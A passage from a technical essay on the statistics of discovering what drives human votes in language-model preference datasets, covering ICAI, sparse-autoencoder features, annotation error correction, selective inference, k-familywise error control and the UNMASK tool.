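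In a larger study of bias, the researchers tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs from PRISM and LMArena, then retested those that looked like problematic biases on about 13,000 pairs. Even if the 13,000 included all the discovery pairs, those would make up less than a tenth of either dataset. AlpacaEval wasn't used for discovery, so its 648 pairs provide an independent test. The preference for numbered lists replicated there, matching 73% of the roughly 79 labels where it applied, about four standard errors above chance. The preference for overly lengthy responses did not clearly replicate, matching 52% of about 520 labels. Another principle had 80% accuracy on AlpacaEval but applied to only about five pairs.

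### Why a proposer that sees the labels needs fresh pairs

Even if annotators chose every label at random, each principle would tend to score slightly above chance, because the model wrote it to fit one of those labels.

The larger problem is that luck affects which principles get tested. Suppose the winning responses in this sample happen to mention food more often than the losing ones. More pairs will then produce a principle about food, so one is more likely to reach the testing step, where the same coincidence helps it pass. Dividing the significance threshold by 400 accounts only for the 400 principles tested, not for the others that the model would have proposed if the coin flips had come out differently.

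Even when the list of principles is fixed in advance, some can score well by chance. Among 400 principles with no real effect, each relevant to 100 pairs, the best will match about 65% of the labels. That luck does not carry over to pairs that weren't used to propose or filter the principles, where the same principle would be expected to match only 50%.

A proposer that isn't given labels avoids this problem. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to compare each text with five others from the dataset and propose features that distinguish it. The method borrows ICAI's clustering step, but selects features by how well they help a second model predict the text itself. On preference data, the resulting features predicted votes at least as well as a list written by experts. Like the SAE's features, these are found without labels, so a researcher can test them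 on every pair.

The drawback is that a feature can describe text well and have nothing to do with votes. Giving the model the labels makes it more likely to propose features that are related to votes, but the researcher then has to set data aside to check them. Keeping half the pairs for confirmation raises the standard error by a factor of √2, so an effect must be about 41% larger to reach the same significance. That loss of precision is minor on a dataset as large as LMArena but too great with 30 pairs.

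The other way to avoid the problem is to write the list beforehand. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) keeps ICAI's method but runs most of its experiments on 40 fixed traits. It also adds confidence intervals and Bonferroni-corrected tests, which ICAI lacks. Its main measure, strength, is ICAI's ranking score divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. On 10,000 LMArena pairs, more structured formatting has a strength of 0.17 and refusing to answer has a strength of −0.05.

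These tests are slightly too lenient. The toolkit chooses the direction of each one-tailed test after seeing the direction of the effect in the data. This doubles the false positive rate, so a nominal familywise error rate of 5% could be as high as 10%. The list also isn't fully independent of the data, because its sources include traits that automated searches had found in feedback datasets. With 10,000 pairs, neither flaw could produce a strength of 0.17.

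Fixed traits also make results easier to compare. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts and two non-experts labelled each pair. Findeis and colleagues measured the same traits in all four sets of labels, and the strengths differed by at most 0.02 between the two expert sets and between the two non-expert sets. They also ran ICAI on 1,000 of these pairs, which produced three principles for the experts. Two of the three were about detailed explanations, and none had exactly the same wording as a principle for the non-experts.

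### The SAE method against ICAI

Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, using the top ten features from each approach. They put each approach's ten features into a regression that controlled for length and counted the significant ones. Then they put all twenty into a joint regression, where a feature counts only if it adds information beyond the other nineteen.

| Dataset | SAE, separate | ICAI, separate | SAE, joint | ICAI, joint |
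| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The SAE method does clearly better on this measure, except on PKU-SafeRLHF. The 21 ICAI features that remain significant in the joint regression show that the SAE misses some patterns, and Movva and colleagues suggest that the two methods are complementary.

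The measure favours the SAE method. Movva and colleagues chose its ten features by the size of their regression coefficients after controlling for length, which is very close to what the test measures. ICAI ranks principles by net correct labels and does not control for length, so a principle that mostly tracks length can rank high and then fail the test. The SAE features also enter the regression as precise numbers, while ICAI's enter as a language model's judgements, which may contain errors. The SAE features could therefore score higher even if their names were poor. A fairer comparison would have one model annotate both sets of features from their descriptions, then measure how well each set predicts votes on unseen pairs.

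Counting significant features also penalises repetition. If ICAI returned ten versions of one true and important preference, few might be significant because the regression controls each one for the other nine. A repetitive list is less useful, but its principles can still be true. The count also doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones, which can be significant in a large dataset.

An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Movva and colleagues developed one of the two methods and designed the test. They did use ICAI's published code and settings, and they report that the result holds with five features per method (ICAI's default) as well as ten.

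Developers may care more about their qualitative finding that none of ICAI's LMArena principles suggested users prefer unsafe responses. ICAI's preference for broadly applicable principles probably explains part of this. In the Feedback Forensics data, one response was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 LMArena pairs, but voters chose the more offensive one about 87% of the time. The principle that voters prefer the more offensive response therefore has a strength of 0.005, which puts it near the bottom of any ranking, and ICAI's 10% rule would discard it.

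Language models can measure such preferences when asked about them. On LMArena, the SAE's refusal feature has a frequency of about 0.16 and a win-rate change of about −0.31, which multiply to a strength of roughly −0.05. Findeis and colleagues also got −0.05 by asking a model directly which response refuses. The match is partly luck, since only the SAE figure controls for response length and the two methods may not count the same responses as refusals. But it suggests that ICAI's weakness here is in proposing and ranking principles.

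### How well a name must fit

To name an SAE feature, Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with other samples to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, a second model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits the description better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). Description fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. They name the feature with the candidate that has the highest correlation, and keep the feature in the analysis if that correlation is significant after a Bonferroni correction across features.

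The correction accounts for the 32 features but not for the choice among five candidate descriptions for each feature. With 32 tests on 300 pairs each, a correlation must reach about 0.18 to pass. Counting all 160 candidates raises that threshold to about 0.21. If every description were worthless and the candidates were independent, the chance of at least one feature keeping its name would be about 12%, not the intended 5%. Picking the best of five also inflates the reported fidelity, by up to about 0.07 when the candidates are equally good. Scoring only the winners on 300 new pairs would fix both problems and add 9,600 judgments to the 48,000 already needed.

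Both correlations are low, which matters more than the gap between 0.18 and 0.21. At a correlation of 0.18, the description accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature. In the simplest case, where the feature and the marks each point to A half the time and to B the other half, the description picks the response that the feature points to 59% of the time. A developer who relabelled pairs using that description would be wrong about the feature in about two pairs out of five.

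A larger sample would make it even easier for a bad name to pass. With 3,000 pairs instead of 300, a correlation of 0.06 would be enough. Many of the published names probably have correlations far above the minimum, but readers can't tell without seeing the correlations.

The 300 pairs used to measure fidelity also exclude pairs where the feature is inactive. If a name fits many of those excluded pairs too, a developer who searches the dataset by name will collect the wrong examples. A name can also be too narrow. The LMArena feature named for refusing the user's request is active in 16% of pairs, but when Movva and colleagues had a model look for explicit refusals, it found one in only 8.8% of the dataset, so explicit refusals can account for at most slightly more than half of the pairs where the feature is active. The rest may contain milder evasions, which a developer might want to treat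 differently.

Carlson notes that the descriptions supplied with many SAEs are usually poor on data the SAE was not trained on. He has a model write new descriptions from the dataset under study and scores them on held-out texts.

### When the annotating model is wrong

In ICAI, the feature depends on how the annotating model applies the sentence, so a different model can produce a different feature under the same name. Findeis and colleagues measured how closely models follow human judgment by having two of their team label ten traits on 101 LMArena pairs without seeing the models' annotations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the annotator they chose for their main experiments, agreed with the humans 80% of the time on whether a trait was relevant. Where both considered it relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, ranging from 95% for verbosity to 64% for factual correctness.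 The humans agreed with each other on factual correctness 90% of the time, so the trait is not simply too vague to judge.

Older models did worse on some traits. GPT-4o-mini, the model used in ICAI's bias study, agreed with the humans about the relevance of structured formatting only 37% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5-mini.

Findeis and colleagues also annotated about 5,000 comparisons between chatbots with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When both annotators found a significant difference, they agreed on its direction in 95.5% of cases. The measured strength varied much more between them. For casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat, compared with GPT-4o, one annotator gave a strength of 0.03 and the other 0.63. For politeness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, they gave +0.47 and −0.22. These figures describe chatbots rather than voters' preferences, but both are measured with the same kind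 of annotation.

What such errors do to an estimate depends on whether they are related to the votes. If the annotator picks the correct response with probability a and its mistakes are random, then

observed effect = (2a − 1) × true effect

where the effect is the win rate's distance from 50%. A true win rate of 60% would appear as 57.6% with 88% accuracy, and as 52.8% with 64% accuracy. Random errors hide real patterns and make the others look weaker, but they don't create new ones.

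Related errors can create a false pattern. Suppose voters ignore accuracy and choose the better-formatted response 62% of the time, and that accuracy and formatting are unrelated. An annotator that can't tell which response is more accurate might pick the better-formatted one. If it did so in 72% of pairs and judged the rest correctly, it would be right about accuracy 64% of the time, the same rate as Gemini on factual correctness. The responses it marked as more accurate would win 59% of votes, although no voter cared about accuracy.

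There is some reason to suspect this on LMArena, where factual correctness has a strength of 0.11. The annotating model tends to mark the same responses as more correct, better formatted, longer and more confident. Findeis and colleagues say that these associations are often likely to be true but that the model's biases may exaggerate them.

Vague principles have a similar weakness. A model given a principle like "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", one of ICAI's significant features on LMArena, may just vote for the response it would have picked without the principle. GPT-4o matched 73% of the original AlpacaEval labels without any principles, so a vague principle could predict votes well without explaining them.

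### Correcting the errors with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a few careful labels to correct many cheap ones. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain the method for averages, and strength is an average. Give each pair a score of +1 if the response with more of the trait won, −1 if it lost, and 0 if the trait doesn't apply. A model can score every pair, and people can score a random subset. The corrected estimate is

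(average model score on pairs without human scores) + (average of human score minus model score on pairs with both)

The second term estimates the model's average error and removes it, so the estimate remains valid even if the model is poor.

For example, suppose people have scored 500 of 10,000 pairs. The model's average score is 0.11 on the other 9,500. On the 500, the model's average is 0.12 and the human average is 0.05, so the correction is −0.07 and the corrected strength is 0.04. If the trait is relevant to half the pairs and the human and model scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.021. The 95% interval then runs from about 0 to 0.08, so the pattern may not exist. The model's scores alone would have given a very precise but wrong estimate of 0.11, with a standard error of 0.007.

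Using only the 500 human scores would also give a valid estimate, but with a standard error of 0.032, so the model's scores help here. But when the human sample is a small share of the data and the human and model scores have equal variance, the basic method is more precise than human scores alone only if the correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.5.

On the same assumptions, a correction based on the 101 pairs that Findeis and colleagues labelled would be uncertain by about ±0.09. That is precise enough to tell a good annotator from a bad one, but too coarse to correct most of the LMArena strengths, the largest of which is 0.17.

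The guarantee holds only if the human-scored pairs are a random sample of the data and were not used to train the model. Song and colleagues show with data on house prices that reusing training data this way produces intervals that are too narrow and miss the true value too often. Rewriting the prompt until the annotator's scores match the 500 human scores would be a similar mistake.

The standard setting also assumes a missing outcome and known predictors, whereas in preference data the votes are known and the feature is uncertain. Strength avoids this problem because each score combines the feature and the vote into one number. But a regression that also controls for length needs a version of the method that allows for errors in the predictors.

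Human scores are not always a firm standard either. The two people in the Feedback Forensics study agreed 82% of the time on whether a trait was relevant, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.34 and was only 0.09 for politeness. For a trait like politeness, the correction moves the estimate towards one person's reading of "polite", and another careful person's scores could move it elsewhere.

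## Selective inference: estimating a pattern that was picked because it looked strong

The estimate at the top of the list tends to be too large, even when every feature is measured perfectly. Statisticians call this post-selection bias the winner's curse. If 32 features have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the most extreme estimate will typically be about 2.3 points from zero, in either direction.

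A correction for multiple tests helps an analyst decide whether a pattern exists, but a developer also needs to know how big it is. A true effect of 1 point may not justify relabelling anything, even if the reported effect was 4 points. Selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with quantities chosen by looking at the data, offers several ways to estimate them that account for that selection.

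### How badly ordinary intervals fail

Neufeld and colleagues simulated ordinary 90% intervals for the best-looking of 100 candidates, each with one estimate and a standard error of 1. Ninety-nine candidates had a true effect of zero, and the other had one of 0, 3.5 or 7. They generated 2,000 datasets for each of these three values.

| True effect of the one candidate that may be real | How often the winner's 90% interval contains the truth |
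| --- | --- |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.85% |
| 3.5 (medium) | 77.9% |
| 7 (strong) | 88.8% |

The first row follows from arithmetic. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the winner's interval can include zero only if all 100 estimates are below 1.645 standard errors. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

In the medium case, a null candidate sometimes wins. When the real candidate wins, its estimate is more likely than usual to overstate the effect by chance. In the strong case, the same candidate wins almost every time, so the choice hardly depends on the data. The LMArena vote against refusals is an example of the strong case.

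### Intervals that hold for every feature at once

One remedy is to widen every interval until they are all likely to be right together. For m features and an error rate α, the Bonferroni version is

estimate ± z(1 − α/(2m)) × standard error

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with probability p below it. For 32 features and α = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.16 instead of the usual 1.96. With at least 95% probability, all 32 intervals contain their true values, so the interval for whichever feature the analyst picks does too. The analyst may pick the largest, the most alarming or the one that suits an argument, and doesn't have to explain the choice.

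The analyst has to decide which features count towards m. Grosso and colleagues describe the same problem in physics, where a graduate student might count only the range scanned in one analysis, while the spokesperson for the experiment might count every analysis the collaboration has run. In the seven-dataset study by Movva and colleagues, someone interested only in LMArena would count its 22 named features and use a multiplier of 3.05. Someone who reads all seven lists and quotes the most striking result should count all 160 named features, which raises the multiplier to 3.6.

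Simultaneous intervals are wider but still centred on the original estimate, so a reader who remembers only that estimate will probably overestimate the pattern's strength.

### Conditioning on the fact that a feature was reported

Conditional inference considers only the datasets in which the feature would have been reported. Suppose an estimate X is normally distributed around the true effect θ with standard error σ, and a tool reports the feature only if X is more than c away from zero. Without selection, the probability of an estimate of x or more is 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since we only see features that passed, we divide by the probability of passing in either direction:

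P(X ≥ x | reported) = [1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((c − θ)/σ) + Φ((−c − θ)/σ)], for x > c

This is a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with the middle cut out and the rest scaled up so that its area is 1. The 95% interval contains every value of θ for which the formula gives a probability between 0.025 and 0.975. The θ that gives 0.5 is a sensible corrected estimate, because it is as likely to be too high as too low.

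For example, suppose a feature has an estimated effect of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1, and the reporting threshold is 2. The ordinary p-value is 0.012. But the estimate for a feature with no effect exceeds 2 in 4.6% of datasets and 2.5 in 1.2%, so 27% of reported null features will look at least this strong, and the p-value given that the feature was reported is 0.27.

| Estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
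| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 to 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.7 to 5.5 |

An estimate that barely passes the threshold shrinks almost to nothing, while one that passes comfortably hardly changes.

The interval depends on the exact reporting rule. If the tool had reported only features that appeared to raise the win rate, the same estimate of 2.5 would give an interval from −5.0 to 4.3. Under that rule, a feature with a strongly negative effect would be reported only in the rare cases where chance pushed its estimate just above 2, and an estimate of 2.5 is too close to 2 to rule that out.

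If the tool reports only the largest estimate, the second-largest replaces c and the second term in the denominator disappears. Neufeld and colleagues note that the resulting interval is nearly the ordinary one when the largest estimate is well ahead, but extremely wide when the top two are close. Other statisticians have proved that intervals of this general type can have infinite average width. Adding a little random noise before choosing which estimate to report, and accounting for that noise in the formula, makes the intervals much narrower.

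Conditional inference also requires expressing the selection rule mathematically. This is easy when the rule is a threshold, but infeasible for Inverse Constitutional AI, because nobody can calculate how likely its language model would have been to propose a given principle if the labels had been different.

### Should a guarantee hold overall, or for the feature that was picked?

Statisticians disagree about which guarantee an interval should offer. Simultaneous intervals have unconditional coverage, meaning that the interval for the selected feature contains the true value at least at the stated rate, averaged over all datasets. Conditional coverage is stricter because it requires that rate among only the datasets in which that particular feature was selected.

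Neufeld and colleagues show the difference with a simulation in which one candidate has a true effect of four standard errors and the rest have none. They compare ordinary 90% intervals with intervals widened using the Bonferroni correction.

| Datasets counted | Bonferroni intervals | Ordinary intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The real effect was picked | 100% | 93.6% |
| A wrong winner was picked | 81.1% | 0% |

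Bonferroni exceeds the nominal 90% coverage overall, but falls below it when a null candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues argue that this is the worst case in which to fall short. Their example is a government that tests several programmes and adopts the one with the best result. If it adopts the wrong one, it is also more likely to be misled about how well that programme works, so it is "wrong twice". A developer who relabels data because of the top feature on a list faces much the same risk.

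But the figures imply that a null candidate won in about 9% of the simulated datasets, and that it both won and had a wrong Bonferroni interval in only about 1.7% of them. Someone who uses the method on many datasets might well accept that error rate.

Conditional inference also discards evidence, because it uses only how far an estimate lies beyond the selection threshold, not the fact that it passed. Suppose one of LMArena's 22 named features has an estimate 3.5 standard errors from zero. It passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.05, so the analyst reports an effect. Conditional on passing, however, its p-value is 0.20, and its 95% interval includes zero. A feature with no effect would pass the threshold only 0.23% of the time, so passing is itself strong evidence of an effect.

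Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that conditional coverage can be so demanding that it leaves almost no power to detect anything, and that unconditional coverage may then be a more realistic goal. For preference data, simultaneous tests seem best for deciding whether a pattern exists, because the evidence from passing the threshold should count. The conditional correction seems more useful for estimating the size of the effect. In the example, it reduces the estimate from 3.5 standard errors to about 2.3. For a feature active in 12% of LMArena pairs, where the standard error is very roughly 1.8 points, that would mean an estimate of 4 points instead of 6.

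### Splitting the pairs, or splitting the numbers

Data splitting gives conditional coverage with ordinary intervals because the confirmation half plays no part in choosing the pattern. The selection rule doesn't need to be written down, so splitting works even if a language model or a person browsing the data chose the pattern.

Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. If a share ε of the pairs goes to discovery, the standard error from the remaining pairs is 1/√(1 − ε) times the standard error from all of them. Using 90% of the data for discovery more than triples it. Splitting can also leave no data for estimating a rare feature. A feature active in only five pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of being absent from a random confirmation half. *Data carving* recovers some of the lost precision by also using the information in the discovery half that selection didn't use up, but it requires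 a conditional formula, and Neufeld and colleagues say software for it is not readily available.

Data thinning splits each estimate instead of splitting the pairs. Start with an estimate X that is normally distributed with a known standard error σ. Draw a random number W from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard error, then compute

X₁ = X + γW and X₂ = X − W/γ

X₁ and X₂ both have the same average as X. They are jointly normal with covariance σ² − σ² = 0, so they are independent. An analyst can therefore use X₁ to choose the top feature and X₂ to estimate its effect, as if X₂ came from a new dataset. The constant γ controls how the information is divided between X₁ and X₂. With γ = 1, both have a standard error of √2 × σ, the same as with two halves of the data.

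Thinning needs only the estimates and their uncertainties, so a reader could in principle apply it to a published table. But the features in such tables are usually correlated, and the added noise must be correlated in the same way. If the estimates for refusals and noncommittal answers tend to rise and fall together by chance, the noise added to them must too. Published tables rarely include these correlations. Because the noise is random, two analysts with the same data can also select different features as the strongest. An analyst should therefore fix the random seed in advance, to avoid redrawing the noise until a favourite feature comes out on top.

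Individual votes can't be thinned exactly, because a yes-or-no outcome can't be divided into two independent parts. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) gives an approximate method for the lasso, a regression that selects features by setting weak coefficients to zero. The method adds noise to each outcome for the selection step and subtracts the same noise for the estimation step. A vote of 1 might become 1.4 in one copy and 0.6 in the other. The two copies of a single vote aren't independent, but with enough votes the selected features and the final estimates behave almost as if they were independent, because both steps depend on the votes mainly through sums that are approximately normal.

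In simulations with 40 features, ten of which had real effects, the method's 90% intervals for logistic regression had the right coverage and were narrower than those from splitting the data in half. After Perry and colleagues adjusted the noise and the standard errors, the method also worked when observations came in correlated groups of ten. That is encouraging for datasets in which one annotator casts many votes.

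They also applied score thinning to a survey of 152 pupils in Glasgow. In a model that ignored friendships, boys' odds of smoking were 0.30 times girls' odds, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.81. When they used score thinning to select from 50 variables describing the friendship network, the estimate became 0.43, with an interval from 0.06 to 3.1. The original association may simply reflect who was friends with whom. They couldn't split the data because the 50 variables were calculated from the whole network.

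The theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. This assumption suits a dataset with 32 features and 25,000 pairs much better than one with thousands of features and a few hundred texts.

### Thousands of features and a few hundred texts

Carlson works in the second situation and tests every feature on the same texts, without setting half of them aside for discovery. His SAE learned its features from other text and he doesn't filter them, so the only selection is in which results pass the test. He handles that by controlling the number of false discoveries.

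Carlson turns each text into a row of roughly 10,000 zeros and ones, one per SAE feature, with a 1 if the feature is active anywhere in the text. He drops features that never occur in the texts, which leaves between 4,697 and 5,548 to test, depending on the study. In an experiment, he tests each feature by comparing how often it appears in treatment and control texts. He sets aside 10–20% of the texts, but only to check the descriptions that a language model later writes for the significant features.

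With this many tests, insisting on no false discoveries would mean missing many real ones. Carlson therefore controls the k-familywise error rate, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 1, this is the ordinary familywise error rate. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, the chance of five or more false discoveries is at most 5%, so a list of 17 discoveries very probably contains at least 13 real ones.

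The simplest way to achieve this is to reject every feature whose p-value is at most

k × α / m

where m is the number of tests. To see why it works, let V be the number of false rejections. Each feature with no effect is rejected with probability at most kα/m, and there are at most m of them, so the average of V is at most kα. A count that averages kα can't reach k more than a fraction α of the time, because those occasions alone would push the average above kα. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent.

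For 5,420 features and α = 0.05, the ordinary Bonferroni threshold is 4.43 standard errors. Setting k = 5 lowers it to 4.07, a surprisingly small reduction given that the rule then tolerates up to four false discoveries. The rule is cautious because it must cover the worst possible dependence between tests, in which false discoveries almost always occur in groups. If the tests were independent, a threshold of about 3.6 would be enough.

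### Learning the threshold from the data

Real features fall between these extremes. Several SAE features may respond to nearly the same words, so one chance difference between the groups can produce several false discoveries at once. Carlson uses a procedure by the statisticians Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that estimates the dependence between features instead of assuming the worst case.

For each text i, the program draws a random number ξᵢ from a standard normal distribution. For each feature j, it then computes

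Sⱼ = (1/√n) × Σᵢ ξᵢ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ)

where n is the number of texts, Xᵢⱼ is the quantity whose average is being tested, and X̄ⱼ is its sample average. Subtracting the average removes any real effect. Multiplying all the features of a text by the same random number preserves the correlations between them. The program repeats this many times, recording the k-th largest value of |Sⱼ| each time, and uses the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold. Usually it first divides each feature's result by its standard error so that common features don't dominate.

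The *step-down* part can add more discoveries. Most features that have already passed the threshold presumably have effects, so the threshold no longer has to account for false discoveries among them. The program recalculates it for the remaining features and repeats until no new ones pass. When k is greater than 1, each recalculation must still include k − 1 of the features that passed, because that many may be false discoveries.

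For example, with k = 1 and simple p-values, seven of the 22 named LMArena features pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/22 = 0.0023. If those seven are real, at most 15 null features remain, so the next threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. With 5,420 features, removing a hundred barely changes the threshold, so most of the gain must come from the estimated correlations and from k.

### What the method found in economics texts

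Carlson reanalysed texts from several published experiments, using α = 0.05 throughout.

| Experiment | Texts analysed | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses about why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
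| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, Andre and colleagues showed some households an expert account in which pent-up demand after the pandemic caused inflation. The next day they asked people to explain inflation in their own words. Researchers coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. Carlson's search found a feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" that rose by almost the same amount, which is good evidence that the method can recover a known effect.

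In the hand-coded results, mentions of an energy crisis also fell. Among the features that fell, Carlson found none specifically about energy, but several about the war in Ukraine and about international actors. He suggests that the expert account turned people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. He also found increases in language about greed and about Joe Biden taking office, which the original coding scheme had missed. The bootstrap added little here, since the k = 1 procedure found 106 features and plain Bonferroni would have found 97.

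The results of the news experiment depend much more on k. At k = 1, none of the three discoveries had a description that passed Carlson's quality check, and one concerned the word "a" or "an" before "result". At k = 5, the discoveries also include supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages.

In the campaign experiment, participants learned that another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. They then saw a message implying that the person had joined either before or after reading an article supporting the campaign. All five discoveries at k = 1 were about reading or citing an article. With k = 5, Carlson also found a rise of nearly ten points in references to academic credentials. The original researchers had run a separate experiment to test whether the article's credibility mattered.

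The least surprising result was that emails written with access to ChatGPT were much more likely to contain the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

### How far to trust these lists

A k of 5 allows a larger share of false discoveries in a short list than in a long one. Four false discoveries would be 2.5% of the 162 in the first experiment but 27% of the 15 in the campaign experiment. Carlson recommends choosing k beforehand, or fixing a small set of values such as 1, 5 and 10 and reporting the smallest at which each discovery appears. This is a good rule because an analyst who raises k until the list looks interesting loses the stated guarantee. He used k = 5 in all four analyses, which is reassuring, although he did not preregister them.

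The method is more reliable for choosing which features to list than for estimating their effects. Suppose a feature's true effect is three standard errors and the threshold is four. The feature will pass in only 16% of datasets, and when it does, its estimate will average about 4.5 standard errors, 1.5 times the true effect. A stricter threshold makes this exaggeration worse. Carlson's charts show the largest effects first, so some of the figures near the top are probably too high. His method can produce simultaneous intervals, but they are also centred on the uncorrected estimates.

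The mathematical guarantee applies to large samples, and 138 emails is not obviously large. One condition is that log⁵(pn)/n shrinks towards zero, where p is the number of features and n the number of texts. For the emails it is about 3,300. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance at this size, although the figure doesn't show that the method failed, because the theory leaves the constants unspecified. Carlson suggests running the analysis on made-up treatment assignments to see whether it reports too many effects. In the campaign experiment, that check revealed no problem even with k above 1,700.

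The error guarantee doesn't cover the descriptions, which Carlson assesses separately. He treats a feature as well described if a language model, using only the description, correctly classifies more than 75% of the held-out texts by whether the feature is present. This test is too easy for rare features, because if a feature appears in 5% of texts, a description that never matches anything scores 95%. Carlson defines precision and recall, which would reveal this problem, but doesn't use them in these applications. Even without this problem, an accuracy score based on about 35 held-out emails would have a standard error of around seven percentage points.

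### What would change for preference data

The method transfers easily in one respect, because it can test any average. Strength, the measure from Feedback Forensics, is an average, so an analyst could test whether each feature's strength is zero. Carlson also extends the theory to regression coefficients, so the analyst could control for length.

Conclusions from preference data would be weaker than those in Carlson's examples. There, researchers assigned the treatment at random and the text was the outcome, so any real difference in the text was caused by the treatment. In preference data the vote is the outcome, and nobody assigned lists or refusals to responses at random. Controlling the number of false discoveries would not remove any of the resulting confounds.

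Marking a feature as present if it is active anywhere also suits short survey answers better than long chatbot responses. If a feature has a 1% chance of appearing in any given sentence, it will appear in about 10% of ten-sentence responses and 18% of twenty-sentence responses. If annotators prefer longer responses, thousands of unrelated features could then appear to be preferred. It would be better to record how often a feature occurs per sentence and also control for length.

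The bootstrap would also need a small change. It draws a separate random number for each text because it treats the texts as independent, but votes from the same annotator are not independent. Drawing one number per annotator and applying it to all of that person's votes would account for this.

The larger sample makes the choice of k less important. With 25,000 pairs and about 5,000 features, a feature on which half the pairs differ has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Its estimated win-rate change would have to reach 4.0 points to pass plain Bonferroni, or 3.6 points to pass the simple rule with k = 5. For a feature on which only 1% of pairs differ, the thresholds are 28 and 26 points. A search over thousands of features is most valuable for finding rare patterns that nobody thought to look for, but at this sample size it would find only those with very large effects.

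## UNMASK: false discovery control, held-out replication and edited examples

Searching through thousands of features greatly reduces statistical power. UNMASK, the tool by Ravuru and Srivastava, tests a few hundred patterns and applies stricter criteria to each. A pattern must be significant in the discovery half of the data and again in the confirmation half. A language model then edits the pattern out of real examples to test whether this changes a trained classifier's predictions.

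### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK for text classifiers, and most of their evidence comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each label records whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a rule, a single line of Python that returns true or false. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code's output on the batch and sends faulty rules back for rewriting. From 5,000 examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and broken code.

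Unlike code, an annotating model may not give the same answer every time. In a trial on ten simple features, Qwen3-32B's labels for whether a feature was present matched a program's 94% of the time, but only 85% when the feature combined two conditions.

A rule can still have the wrong name. "Contradictory absolutes in premise and hypothesis", one of the ten final MNLI rules, is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A rule for film reviews is supposed to detect "favorite" in the context of a negation, but its code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" and "another" count as negations. A reader can find such mistakes by reading one line of code, whereas checking the name of an SAE feature takes hundreds of judgements.

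### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, step by step

UNMASK runs 516 Fisher's exact tests, one for each pairing of the 172 rules with the three labels. Each test gives the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the rule and label were unrelated.

For example, one rule is true when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The published percentages imply that the rule was true of only six examples in the confirmation half, five of them contradictions. Since a third of all examples are contradictions, the probability of five or more among six examples would be 13/729, or about 0.018, if the rule were unrelated to the label. The odds ratio is 10, because the odds of a contradiction are 5 to 1 when the rule is true and about 1 to 2 when it is false.

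UNMASK uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate across the 516 tests. With m tests and a target rate α, the procedure works as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k its own threshold, α × k/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

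Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values with α = 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005 for all of them.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | discovery | discovery |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | discovery | discovery |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | discovery | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | discovery | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | discovery | no |
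| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.320 | 0.040 | no | no |
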